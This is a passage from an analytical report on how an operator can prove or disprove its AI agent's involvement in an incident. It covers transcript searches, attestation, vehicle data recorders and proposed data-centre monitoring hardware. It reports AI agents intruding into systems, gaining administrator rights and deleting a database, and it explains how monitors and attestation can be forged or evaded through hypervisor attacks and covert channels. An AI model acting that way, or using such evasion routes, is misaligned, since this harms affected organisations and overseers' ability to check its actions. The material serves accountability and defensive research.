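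All these figures assume that the agent's transcript, if it exists, was among those the firm searched. If there is only a 50% chance of this, a method that finds 90% of the commands in the transcripts it searches will detect only 45% overall. Starting from even odds, the probability of involvement then falls only to 35% if the search finds nothing. With a perfect method, it would fall to 33%. If the transcript was certainly not in the search, the probability stays at 50%, however good the method was. This was the case for the January intrusion in Anthropic's first scan.

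The share of transcripts that a firm searched is a poor guide to the chance that the search would find an incriminating command if there was one. If the firm withholds the only transcript containing the command, out of 10,000, it can truthfully say that it searched 99.99% of them, but its search cannot find the command.

Repeating a search helps less when the searches aren't independent. Two independent searches that each miss 10% of cases would together miss only 1%. But a model that reads the same transcripts twice will probably miss the same cases both times, and it can't find anything in a transcript that nobody supplied.

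### Random samples

An operator with too many transcripts to search can check a random sample. If a fraction p of all transcripts contain an intrusion, the chance that n randomly chosen ones contain none is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if n random transcripts contain no intrusions, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

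For example, if an auditor finds no intrusions in 3,000 random transcripts, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. This assumes the auditor recognizes every intrusion. If the auditor recognizes only 90% of them, the limit rises to about one in 900.

A limit of one in 1,000 would still allow 141 intrusions in the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first scan. The scan found intrusions in six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only a 12% chance of including at least one of the six, so an auditor would usually have reported no intrusions. The auditor would have had to sample about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of including one. The reviews of samples that Anthropic relied on before July were therefore likely to miss something this rare, unless the samples were very large or focused on the riskiest runs.

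The rule of three also applies only to records that could have been selected. Anthropic did not choose its 141,006 runs at random from all its evaluations, so the size of that set did not limit what could have happened in the others. The rule gives an upper limit on how common an act is, but a claim of non-involvement usually concerns a single event. In the 14:05 case, a clean sample of the firm's transcripts would show that its agents rarely delete databases, but it would be little evidence about whether one of them deleted this database.

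### Who checks the searcher

Anthropic designed the scans, ran them on its own records and used its own model to read the results. US Representative Greg Casar sent the company questions about the July incidents on August 10 and received a reply two weeks later. In a second letter, on September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He asked again what period, models and kinds of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later.

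Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. A network log records the connections a machine makes, so it can show that a model reached the internet even if the transcript is missing or the model wrote that everything was simulated. The scans Anthropic has described searched transcripts. In its July report, the company said it and Irregular could have reviewed "evaluation transcripts or network logs more thoroughly", which suggests that at least some network logs existed.

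The letter complains that Anthropic had not released the logs Casar requested, so outsiders could not test its assurances. Anthropic had said in July that it could release only one transcript for the time being, to protect the affected organizations. It published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident with its September report. Outsiders can use it to check Anthropic's account of that incident, but a single transcript can't show that there were no other incidents.

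Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further. It gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, and the two organizations can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. These terms are much more generous than those METR's team had at OpenAI.

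METR's access beyond the known incidents is especially useful for checking a denial, because METR can look in places Anthropic did not. But METR will still depend largely on records Anthropic keeps. If network logs from Irregular's test environments have survived, METR could check the transcripts against them, as Wijk and colleagues did with the message board at OpenAI.

The agreement was useful before METR reported anything. Anthropic found the missed transcripts, and through them the January intrusion, only because it was preparing records for an outsider to read.

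## Attesting which weights and code were running

A transcript can show what a model did, but often the only evidence of which model it was is a name the operator's own software recorded. In the 14:05 case, the firm may say its support agent ran the developer's standard model, while the customer suspects the firm had switched to a cheaper one or a modified copy. The model's identity also matters for later tests of the agent's behavior, which prove little if the firm hands over a different model.

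### Hashes and signed models

A developer can do part of this in advance by publishing a hash of the weights. A model with eight billion weights of two bytes each takes up about 16 gigabytes, while its SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, so a developer can publish it even for a secret model. For example, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If it had published the model's hash at that point and later restored the model for testing, outsiders could confirm that the restored model was the one it had deactivated.

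Matching hashes are strong evidence that two models are the same, but models with different hashes can still behave alike. Operators often shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization), which completely changes its hash but usually has little effect on its behavior. A different hash is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves differently, and an operator can't clear its model just by showing that its hash differs from that of the model in the incident.

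A working model also needs several other files, such as its settings and its tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, for signing all the model's files together. The signing program lists every file with its hash and signs the list. It puts the signature in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

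A successful check shows that the holder of a particular key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. The format accepts many kinds of keys, including those with self-signed certificates, so an investigator still has to find out whose key it was. Google (2025) wants to extend signing to datasets and other material, and suggests that the resulting records could automate much of incident response. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) similarly aims for tamper-proof records about models.

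The firm could keep the signed model file on a disk and answer customers with a different model. To rule this out, the investigator needs evidence from the running machine.

### Remote attestation step by step

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an area that isolates a computation from whoever runs the rest of the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that this environment can keep a cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes and can produce a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. Producing and checking such statements from a distance is called remote attestation.

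Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out the IETF's general architecture for it. A typical attestation works like this:

1. **Measured boot.** When the machine starts, a small program in read-only memory computes a hash of the next program, the bootloader, before starting it. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system, which can do the same for the application. The application can hash the weights as it loads them. Each hash is called a measurement. Because the previous program takes each measurement, a modified bootloader can't vouch for itself.
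2. **Hardware key.** The manufacturer has given the chip a secret key and issued a certificate for it. The certificate shows that signatures from this key come from a genuine chip, as long as nobody has extracted the key.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier, which here is the investigator's software, sends the machine a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. **Signed report.** The machine signs the measurements and the nonce with its hardware key, or with another key that the hardware key vouches for.
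5. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of the software and weights it is willing to accept.

Many chips combine the measurements in a hash chain, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded.

The reference values need as much scrutiny as the signature. If only the firm knows which program produces a given hash, a match shows that the firm ran the program it chose, but not what that program does. The investigator needs a copy of the program, or confirmation of what it does from someone trustworthy who has examined it.

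The nonce proves that the machine signed the report after the verifier sent the challenge, so an investigator who sends a challenge in December, after the incident, gets evidence only about what the machine is running in December. The investigator can establish what was running at 14:05 on the day of the deletion only if somebody collected a report that day. Even then, Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces a report, so reports from 14:00 and 14:10 would not prove that the firm ran the same model in between.

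The machine could include the time in its report, but many trusted execution environments rely on a clock outside the protected area, which the operator may be able to set. A report from the day of the incident is therefore more convincing if an outside timestamping service also signed it.

### GPUs and the cost of protection

Large AI models usually run on graphics processors, or GPUs, so a report from the server's main processor covers only part of the computation. Birkholz and colleagues describe an approach for devices with several parts, in which each part produces its own evidence and a lead part collects it and passes it to the verifier. A server with a protected processor and a protected GPU, such as Nvidia's H100, can follow this pattern. The verifier must also check that both reports came from the same server, because a genuine report from a GPU in another server is not evidence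 about the GPU in this one.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, measured the overhead of protection on CPUs. They ran a quantized version of Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights, in a trusted execution environment on Amazon's cloud. They compared it with the same quantized model without protection and with the full-precision model on an unprotected GPU. A token is a word or part of one. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

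| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Unprotected, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Unprotected, 8 cores at the same hourly price | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Unprotected GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Protection slowed the model by only about 10% but roughly doubled the price, because Amazon's system required a larger machine. Nearly all of the remaining gap came from using ordinary processor cores instead of a GPU. The paper lists the prototype as costing 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but this ratio matches the unprotected setup with four cores. The protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, based on the prices in the table.

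Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished system on protected GPUs to have an overhead as small as fivefold, but they had not built one. They also noted that protection could not yet span several GPUs, which limited the size of the models it could cover. At the prices they measured, no commercial operator would protect all of its traffic just to have evidence in case of a dispute.

### Private Cloud Compute and other deployments

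The best-documented large system is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production build and to list these releases in a public append-only log. Users' devices send data only to servers that can attest that they are running listed software.

The log solves the problem of reference values because anyone can look up a measurement and inspect the software behind it. The log also makes it harder for Apple to run a special version for one user or for a short time without leaving a public entry.

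Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out special access that would let Apple's staff bypass the privacy guarantees, even while fixing a severe outage. In particular, staff can't widen their access by loading more software onto a running server. This rule would help an investigator, because measurements taken at startup don't cover software added later.

Other AI companies also run work inside trusted execution environments, which the industry calls confidential computing. *TDXRay* (2026), a study of attacks on Intel's version, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI alongside Apple as companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private inference, or running a model on data that the server's operator is not supposed to see. Meta's Private Processing, which serves WhatsApp, is one such system.

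The purpose in these cases is to reassure users before they send a message. An investigator needs evidence afterward, and privacy protections can get in the way. Schnabl and colleagues' design, for example, starts each user's session with blank memory and no permanent storage. This prevents leaks between conversations, but it also leaves nothing on the server to examine. Any evidence therefore has to leave the protected area during the session, and someone has to keep it.

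### Tying each output to a model

Schnabl and colleagues' design produces such evidence by attaching an attestation to every reply. It works in three stages:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the protected environment, a program inside that environment makes a smaller version. It signs a statement that links the hashes of the two.
2. **Audit.** The developer loads the model, and an auditor loads a set of tests. Neither can see the other's material. The program runs the tests and signs the result together with the hashes of the model and the tests, and a public log stores this statement.
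3. **Use.** When a user sends a prompt, the program returns the reply with a signed statement that covers

H(model) || prompt || reply || audit result

A user who keeps this statement can later prove which model gave the reply. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could show a court that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed an audit. They add that the system would catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

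In the 14:05 case, the model's developer could return such a statement with every reply to the firm's agent. If the firm produced a transcript in which the model had only suggested a change of settings, the investigator could check that the developer's model had written that reply to that prompt. This would be far better evidence than a transcript that only the firm vouches for. The statement would still need an outside timestamp, because its four parts do not include the time.

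Two gaps would remain. The firm's software may have sent a different command from the one the model wrote, so the firm would have to attest that software too. The firm could also withhold a statement. Each statement covers a single prompt and reply and contains nothing that links it to the next, so forty valid statements do not rule out a forty-first. Schnabl and colleagues say a real system would also need protection against somebody presenting an old message as a new one, which they leave out.

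Attestation would support a denial most if it covered the program that records an agent's actions. An investigator could read the program's code to check that it writes a log entry before sending any command. If it does, proof that this exact program was running, and that the agent had no other way out of the machine, would be evidence that the machine's log was complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggested this use of hardware for their Agent Flight Recorder, but none of the attested systems above offers it for an agent's actions.

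### An attested model can still cause harm

Attestation identifies the model and the software, but it does not show that they behaved well. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026, nobody disputed which model it was running. A perfect attestation would have confirmed that the model was the genuine Claude Opus 4.6, but it would not have helped clear the model of blame.

An attached audit result adds a little evidence, but only about the behavior the auditor tested. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, the attested model gave toxic replies to 2.4% of the prompts in one safety test, or about 12 of 500, and each of those replies could have carried a valid signature. An audit of a quantized model is also only approximate evidence about the full-precision model. The experiment's quantized models answered 49 to 53% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 59%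 for the full-precision version, although a difference in how much text the models could process at once may explain part of the gap.

The measurements also leave out much of what determines an agent's actions. The same weights and software can behave differently when the operator gives a new instruction or the agent reads a web page containing an attacker's text. Unless the signed statement covers the full input, the investigator knows which model acted but not what it was responding to.

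Each attestation report also covers only one machine. A firm with ten servers could attest nine and run a modified agent on the tenth. Finding unattested machines requires other methods. In the 14:05 case, a technician's laptop with the customer's token could have sent the delete command while every attested server was working properly.

A valid attestation report can come from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of the protocol that many systems use to combine attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of combining the two, and none prevented a client from verifying a legitimate server while encrypting its data for a malicious one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing,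 among other systems. An investigator with a valid report may therefore not know whether the machine it describes is the one that answered.

### Published attacks on secure hardware

All of this depends on the hardware protecting its keys and measurements, and researchers have repeatedly broken that protection. The main targets are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the trusted execution environments in most server processors. DDR5 is a newer generation of server memory than DDR4. A hypervisor is the software that runs several virtual machines on one server.

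| Attack | Hardware | Access the attacker needs | Reported cost | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Limited physical access | Under €50 | AMD's chip vouched for a virtual machine with a backdoor |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access | Up to about $1,000 | The researchers extracted attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | The researchers extracted Intel attestation keys and could sign any Intel report |
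| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | Software only | The researchers could forge valid reports |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | Under $200 | The researchers forged reports on Intel TDX |

KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says that Intel and AMD had fixed an earlier attack from the same team with software updates, but that the hardware remained exposed. Keysight (2025) points out that the encryption worked as designed in both DDR4 attacks. The designers had assumed that nobody would interfere with the wires between the processor and its memory.

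*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) is especially damaging to attestation as evidence. The researchers took a key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date, and could then sign reports for software running without any protection. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, describes a forged report that passed at Intel's highest level of trust even though its measurements were nonsense. An investigator who checked only the signature and the security status would have accepted it.

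The attack also undermined GPU attestation, although the researchers did not need to break into a GPU. They passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own, while running a language model chat program with no protection. An operator could use the same weakness to claim that an approved model was running on protected hardware while serving customers something else.

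These attacks also cost much less than people had assumed. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, while they bought theirs on secondhand marketplaces. An attack takes three minutes according to the news report that Schneier quotes, and about 15 minutes according to the forum post.

DDRop followed in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that it is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date Intel TDX system instead of only reading its data. The researchers changed the launch measurement, which a virtual machine uses to prove that it started in a trusted state, so a machine under an attacker's control could pass as a trusted one. They also copied a protected machine's memory and restored the original data, leaving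 no sign of tampering on the machine. An investigator who examined such a server after an incident might find nothing wrong.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack can interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD systems, but claims forged attestation only for Intel TDX. *Mior* (2026) shows that attestation can also be forged on AMD, without physical access to the server.

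### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD consider these physical attacks outside the scope of what their products protect against. Intel took this position on WireTap and Battering RAM, and maintained it for the newer work in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Servers with this weakness will probably remain in use for years.

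The manufacturers have a reasonable case. They designed these products for data centers where the operator guards the building, and a customer who trusts the guards gets real protection from other tenants and remote hackers. But many companies that use the hardware promise more. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticizes exaggerated promises from large and small users of the technology. Chuang and colleagues found many applications that rely on the hardware so that nobody has to trust the operator, and using it to support a claim of non-involvement is an application of this kind.

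### When the operator holds the machine

After an incident, the security of these products may depend on the honesty of the accused operator. It may own the server, control its software and have a key to the room. Such an operator could carry out any attack in the table, and none costs more than about $1,000, a small sum for an AI company facing a large lawsuit.

Birkholz and colleagues write that people can attack a device they physically possess, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but distrust an identical one that belongs to somebody else. An investigator nearly always has to verify a device that belongs to somebody else.

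The strength of a report as evidence therefore depends on where the machine was. If the firm in the 14:05 case rented a server in another company's data center, its staff probably never came near the hardware. To forge a report, the firm would have needed help from an insider at the data center, or a software attack such as Mior that could reach the hypervisor. If the server was in the firm's own office, a valid report adds much less to the firm's word. It still makes a casual lie harder, because a forger would need equipment and the skill to use it.

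TEE.fail discusses two remedies based on location. Users can require proof that a processor is in a recognized cloud data center, or accept reports only from particular processors known to be in secure places. These remedies work well against a stranger who runs a server at home, but poorly if the cloud company is itself the accused operator, because the proof then places the machine in the suspect's own building.

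In Attestable Audits, Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users of their prototype have to trust Amazon, which supplies the secure hardware and runs the data center. This arrangement is fairly convincing if the firm under suspicion is a small one that rents from Amazon, but less so if the dispute is about one of Amazon's own AI systems, because Amazon would then be vouching for itself.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This would also protect against a manufacturer whose signing keys leaked or that deliberately signed false certificates. However, every system would hold the secret weights and test questions, so a breach of any one system could expose them. Methods that recompute an output or prove it mathematically can avoid relying on secure hardware, but they have other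 drawbacks.

Someone who has extracted a key can sign a report about any date and answer a fresh challenge, so the nonce offers no protection. An outside timestamp from the day of the incident would still rule out a report that the operator forged after the customer complained.

Even if the operator is honest, the AI system could be the attacker. An agent can't open a server and attach equipment to it, so the physical attacks are then less of a concern, but Mior needs only control of the hypervisor. An investigator who suspects an agent with administrator rights, like the agents that gained them at OpenAI in July 2026, should check whether it could also have reached the hypervisor. Nothing suggests that the OpenAI agents tampered with attestation.

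## Hardware recorders in vehicles and data centres

Attestation can identify the software on a machine, but it doesn't record what the software does. Recorders in cars already capture some of this. After a crash, the driver may blame the automation and the manufacturer may blame the driver, so regulators want evidence of whether the driver or the automation was in control.

### What a car records

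An event data recorder (EDR) saves a few seconds of data when a car's sensors detect a crash, including the speed and whether the driver was braking. US rules long set the recording period before impact at five seconds, but in December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a rule extending it to 20. The international rules for EDRs do not cover the date, time and place of the crash, the vehicle's identification number or any information about the driver. An EDR can show that a driver did not brake, but an investigator has to establish separately that the data came from the crash in question.

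An automated car needs a second kind of recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, requires one in cars with automated lane keeping, which can steer, accelerate and brake on a highway while the driver does something else. The DSSAD keeps a list of events:

- The automation switches on or off. If it switches off, the entry shows whether the driver pressed a button, steered, braked or accelerated.
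- The system asks the driver to take over, with the reason.
- The system starts or ends an emergency maneuver.
- The system begins to stop the car by itself because the driver has not taken over.
- The automation or the vehicle has a severe failure.
- The car detects a collision, or something triggers the EDR.

Each entry has a date and a time in hours, minutes and seconds, accurate to within one second. The record must also identify the software version. If several events have the same timestamp, the record must show their order, because a driver may grab the wheel and crash within the same second. The entry for the EDR trigger lets an investigator match the two recorders' data and determine when the EDR data was recorded.

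Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, says the UN working group on these recorders aims to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the automated system and the driver. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, the group accepted that others might use DSSAD data to decide liability, but said this was not its main goal. TRL, a British transport research organization, points out that a record of the handover from system to driver helps to determine who was responsible at the time. In 2026 the group's guidance moved into a broader UN regulation on automated driving, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that Sweden asked whether Regulation 157 would be aligned with it.

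If a working DSSAD has no entry for an activation, the automation was probably off, because Regulation 157 requires the recorder to log every activation and an approval authority checks the system before the car goes on sale. The court accepted this kind of inference in *United States v. Robinson*. The 14:05 case has no equivalent record of who was using the customer's token at each moment.

### The 30 seconds before a crash

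US regulators require companies to report crashes even if the automation was off at the moment of impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 systems, which can steer and control speed together but need the driver's full attention. Automation counts as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch it on within that period also counts.

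The order also counts a car as "involved" in a collision between others, even if the car touched nothing, when somebody alleges that its steering or braking contributed. The company must report the most serious crashes, such as those in which somebody died or a car hit a pedestrian, within five days of hearing about them, even if its only source is an unverified news story. Failing to report fully or truthfully can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

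The length of the window matters because "the automation was off when the car crashed" can be true but misleading. In 2022 NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit stationary emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact. At 62 mph a car covers about 90 feet in a second and half a mile in 30 seconds. If the rule had required reports only when the automation was on at impact, a manufacturer could truthfully have left out many such crashes.

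The window also includes crashes where the automation did nothing wrong. A driver may take over on a clear road, drive normally for 25 seconds, then run a red light and crash. The manufacturer still has to report the crash, but a report is not an admission of fault. According to a US government filing on OMB.report, the agency uses the reports to look for patterns that might reveal a safety defect.

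An event data recorder (EDR) that stores only five seconds cannot show whether the automation was on 20 seconds before the crash, so a manufacturer needs a longer record to prove it was off for the whole period in question. For an AI agent, no fixed window would be long enough. An agent can schedule a command for the following week, so it could have caused a deletion at 14:05 even if no agent was running then.

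### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

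Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. In the terms of the 14:05 case, Tesla claimed that its system had been running but had not caused the harm.

The best evidence on this was a "collision snapshot", a package of video and other data the car sent to Tesla within minutes of the crash. The car then deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it did not have them. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovered the deleted data from a copy of the memory of the car's Autopilot computer. The computer also held evidence that the upload had reached Tesla. Tesla then found the snapshot on its own servers. The company said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data were there.

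An expert for the plaintiffs used the recovered data to reconstruct the crash. He testified that Autopilot had been steering, that it had not warned McGee to take over immediately, and that the car's map data marked the area as restricted for automatic steering. The jury still assigned McGee most of the blame.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the awards as $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that trust in Tesla came up several times during the trial.

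In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom denied Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. An appeal was still pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages.

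Tesla's explanation may be true, in which case its search missed a file on its own servers, much as Anthropic's first scan missed the January intrusion. But the plaintiffs could not have told whether this was an honest mistake or a lie, and they could not have shown that Tesla was wrong without the car's computer.

### Cruise's incomplete disclosure

No data was missing in the Cruise case. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

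The taxi's cameras recorded all this, and Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging before they met regulators the next day. Cruise's employees tried to play the full video at several of the meetings, but poor internet connections interrupted it, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that the employees had hoped that showing the video would be enough. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

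Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA, under an earlier version of the crash-reporting order, also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

Cruise had correctly said that another driver caused the first collision. An investigator who stopped there would have cleared the taxi of injuries it caused afterward. Nobody had altered the video, so its hash would have matched, but the regulators depended on the company to show them what the taxi did after that collision.

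Regulation 157 partly addresses this dependence. Investigators must be able to read a DSSAD through a standard interface, even after a serious crash and without the car's main power supply. Police who have the car could then find out, without asking the manufacturer, whether the automation was on. However, the regulation requires only the list of events. The video and sensor data that mattered in these two cases may still be on the manufacturer's servers or in a format that only the manufacturer can read.

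### Proposals for data centers

AI data centers have nothing like a DSSAD. Researchers have proposed several recorders for them, mostly so that governments could check whether others were secretly training dangerous AI models. Some of the same devices could help test an operator's denial that its system caused an incident.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a network tap, a device that records what passes through a cable. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally record which model they hold in memory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines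 devices like these with evidence from people.

| Proposal | What it would record | Who would hold the keys and data | How far it has been built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap (Cankaya and colleagues) | Hashes of all data entering or leaving a cluster | The investigator gets the hashes; the operator keeps the data and the encryption keys | A design and a software simulation |
| Chip snapshots (Shavit) | Hashes of model weights at random moments | The chip holds its signing key; the operator keeps the weights | A high-level design |
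| Sealed chips (Petrie and colleagues) | Signed receipts for computations | The signing key stays inside the enclosure | An early prototype |
| Six layers (Baker and colleagues) | Chip records, network traffic, power use and what employees know | Each side vets the devices; the operator keeps its models confidential | Employee interviews and whistleblowing could start soon; the technical layers need more research |

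### Network taps

Cankaya and colleagues' device would sit on every link between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. When data leave the cluster, it would do the following:

1. It overwrites parts of the message that could carry hidden information, such as unused header fields. Where it needs random numbers, the operator and the investigator generate them jointly so that neither can choose them.
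2. It holds the data briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which limits how much anybody can signal through timing.
3. It hashes the contents and sends the hash to the investigator over a separate optical fiber. A splitter gives the operator a copy of the same light, so the operator can check that nothing except hashes is leaving.

The investigator can later pick any hash and require the operator to supply the matching data. A secure facility then checks the data without showing them to the investigator. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because each can observe what the other's equipment sends.

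Such a tap would give much better evidence of completeness than an ordinary log. In the 14:05 case, suppose all traffic from the servers that run the firm's agent passed through one. A delete command could not leave without producing a hash. If the investigator asked for everything sent at 14:05 and the firm withheld the command, one hash would have no matching data. The firm could claim to have lost the data, but the investigator would know that something was missing and when it was sent. A tap at the model developer's data center would be less useful here, because it would record the model's request for the command but not what the firm's software did with it.

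Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Like Anthropic's scans, random checks would probably miss a single bad record among millions. An investigator who knows the time of the incident can instead check every record from that minute.

The operator would have to store about 750 gigabytes of data a minute for each link running at its full 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect the cost of storage to be negligible next to that of a modern data center, but it might be significant for a small firm.

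Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, less than a two-thousandth of the capacity of one such link. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans up traffic at full speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could produce a demonstration in a few months.

Some hidden channels would remain. AI chips do not always produce the same output from the same input, so a checker has to accept small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Somebody could then run that model on a machine with no tap. Making the chips' outputs exactly repeatable would close most of this channel.

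Baker and colleagues also consider taps between individual chips, which would reveal more about what each chip was computing. The strongest versions would require companies to redesign the hardware that connects the chips.

### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit's proposal would record what a chip holds in memory instead of what it sends. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) would pause the chip and copy its part of the model's weights to the operator's storage. The firmware would then either save a hash of this copy where the operator cannot change it, or sign the hash and send it to a server the investigator trusts. The random timing would prevent the operator from swapping in a different model just before a scheduled snapshot.

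An inspector who later finds the hash can require the operator to produce the weights and the records of how it trained them. Rerunning part of the training would show whether those records are genuine. Inspectors would also examine the chips for signs of tampering.

The system is good at catching long training runs. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average. Inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of the one used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a run about 400 times larger, 60 chips would be enough, because many more of the company's chips would hold evidence of it.

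The snapshot method is much worse at catching an incident that lasts minutes. If the agent in the 14:05 case ran on eight chips for ten minutes, the chance that any of them saved a snapshot during that time would be about one in 180. More frequent snapshots would raise this chance but also interrupt the chips more often. Even a snapshot taken at the right moment would show which model was loaded but not what it wrote.

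Shavit designed the method with training in mind and mentions only briefly that it might also work for a deployed model. Many AI chips sold before 2023 lack the necessary security features. However, Nvidia had already used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips, so part of the mechanism has a commercial precedent.

### Sealed chips and receipts

Petrie and colleagues call their devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, and all the chip's data would have to pass through that processor. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the secret key used to sign the device's records. The owner could still destroy a device but should not be able to forge its signature.

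The guarantee processor would issue signed receipts showing what data the chip had processed and how. Other guarantee processors could combine these receipts into a statement that reveals less, such as "these chips did no AI work in June". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock as a requirement, which would matter in a dispute about what happened at 14:05.

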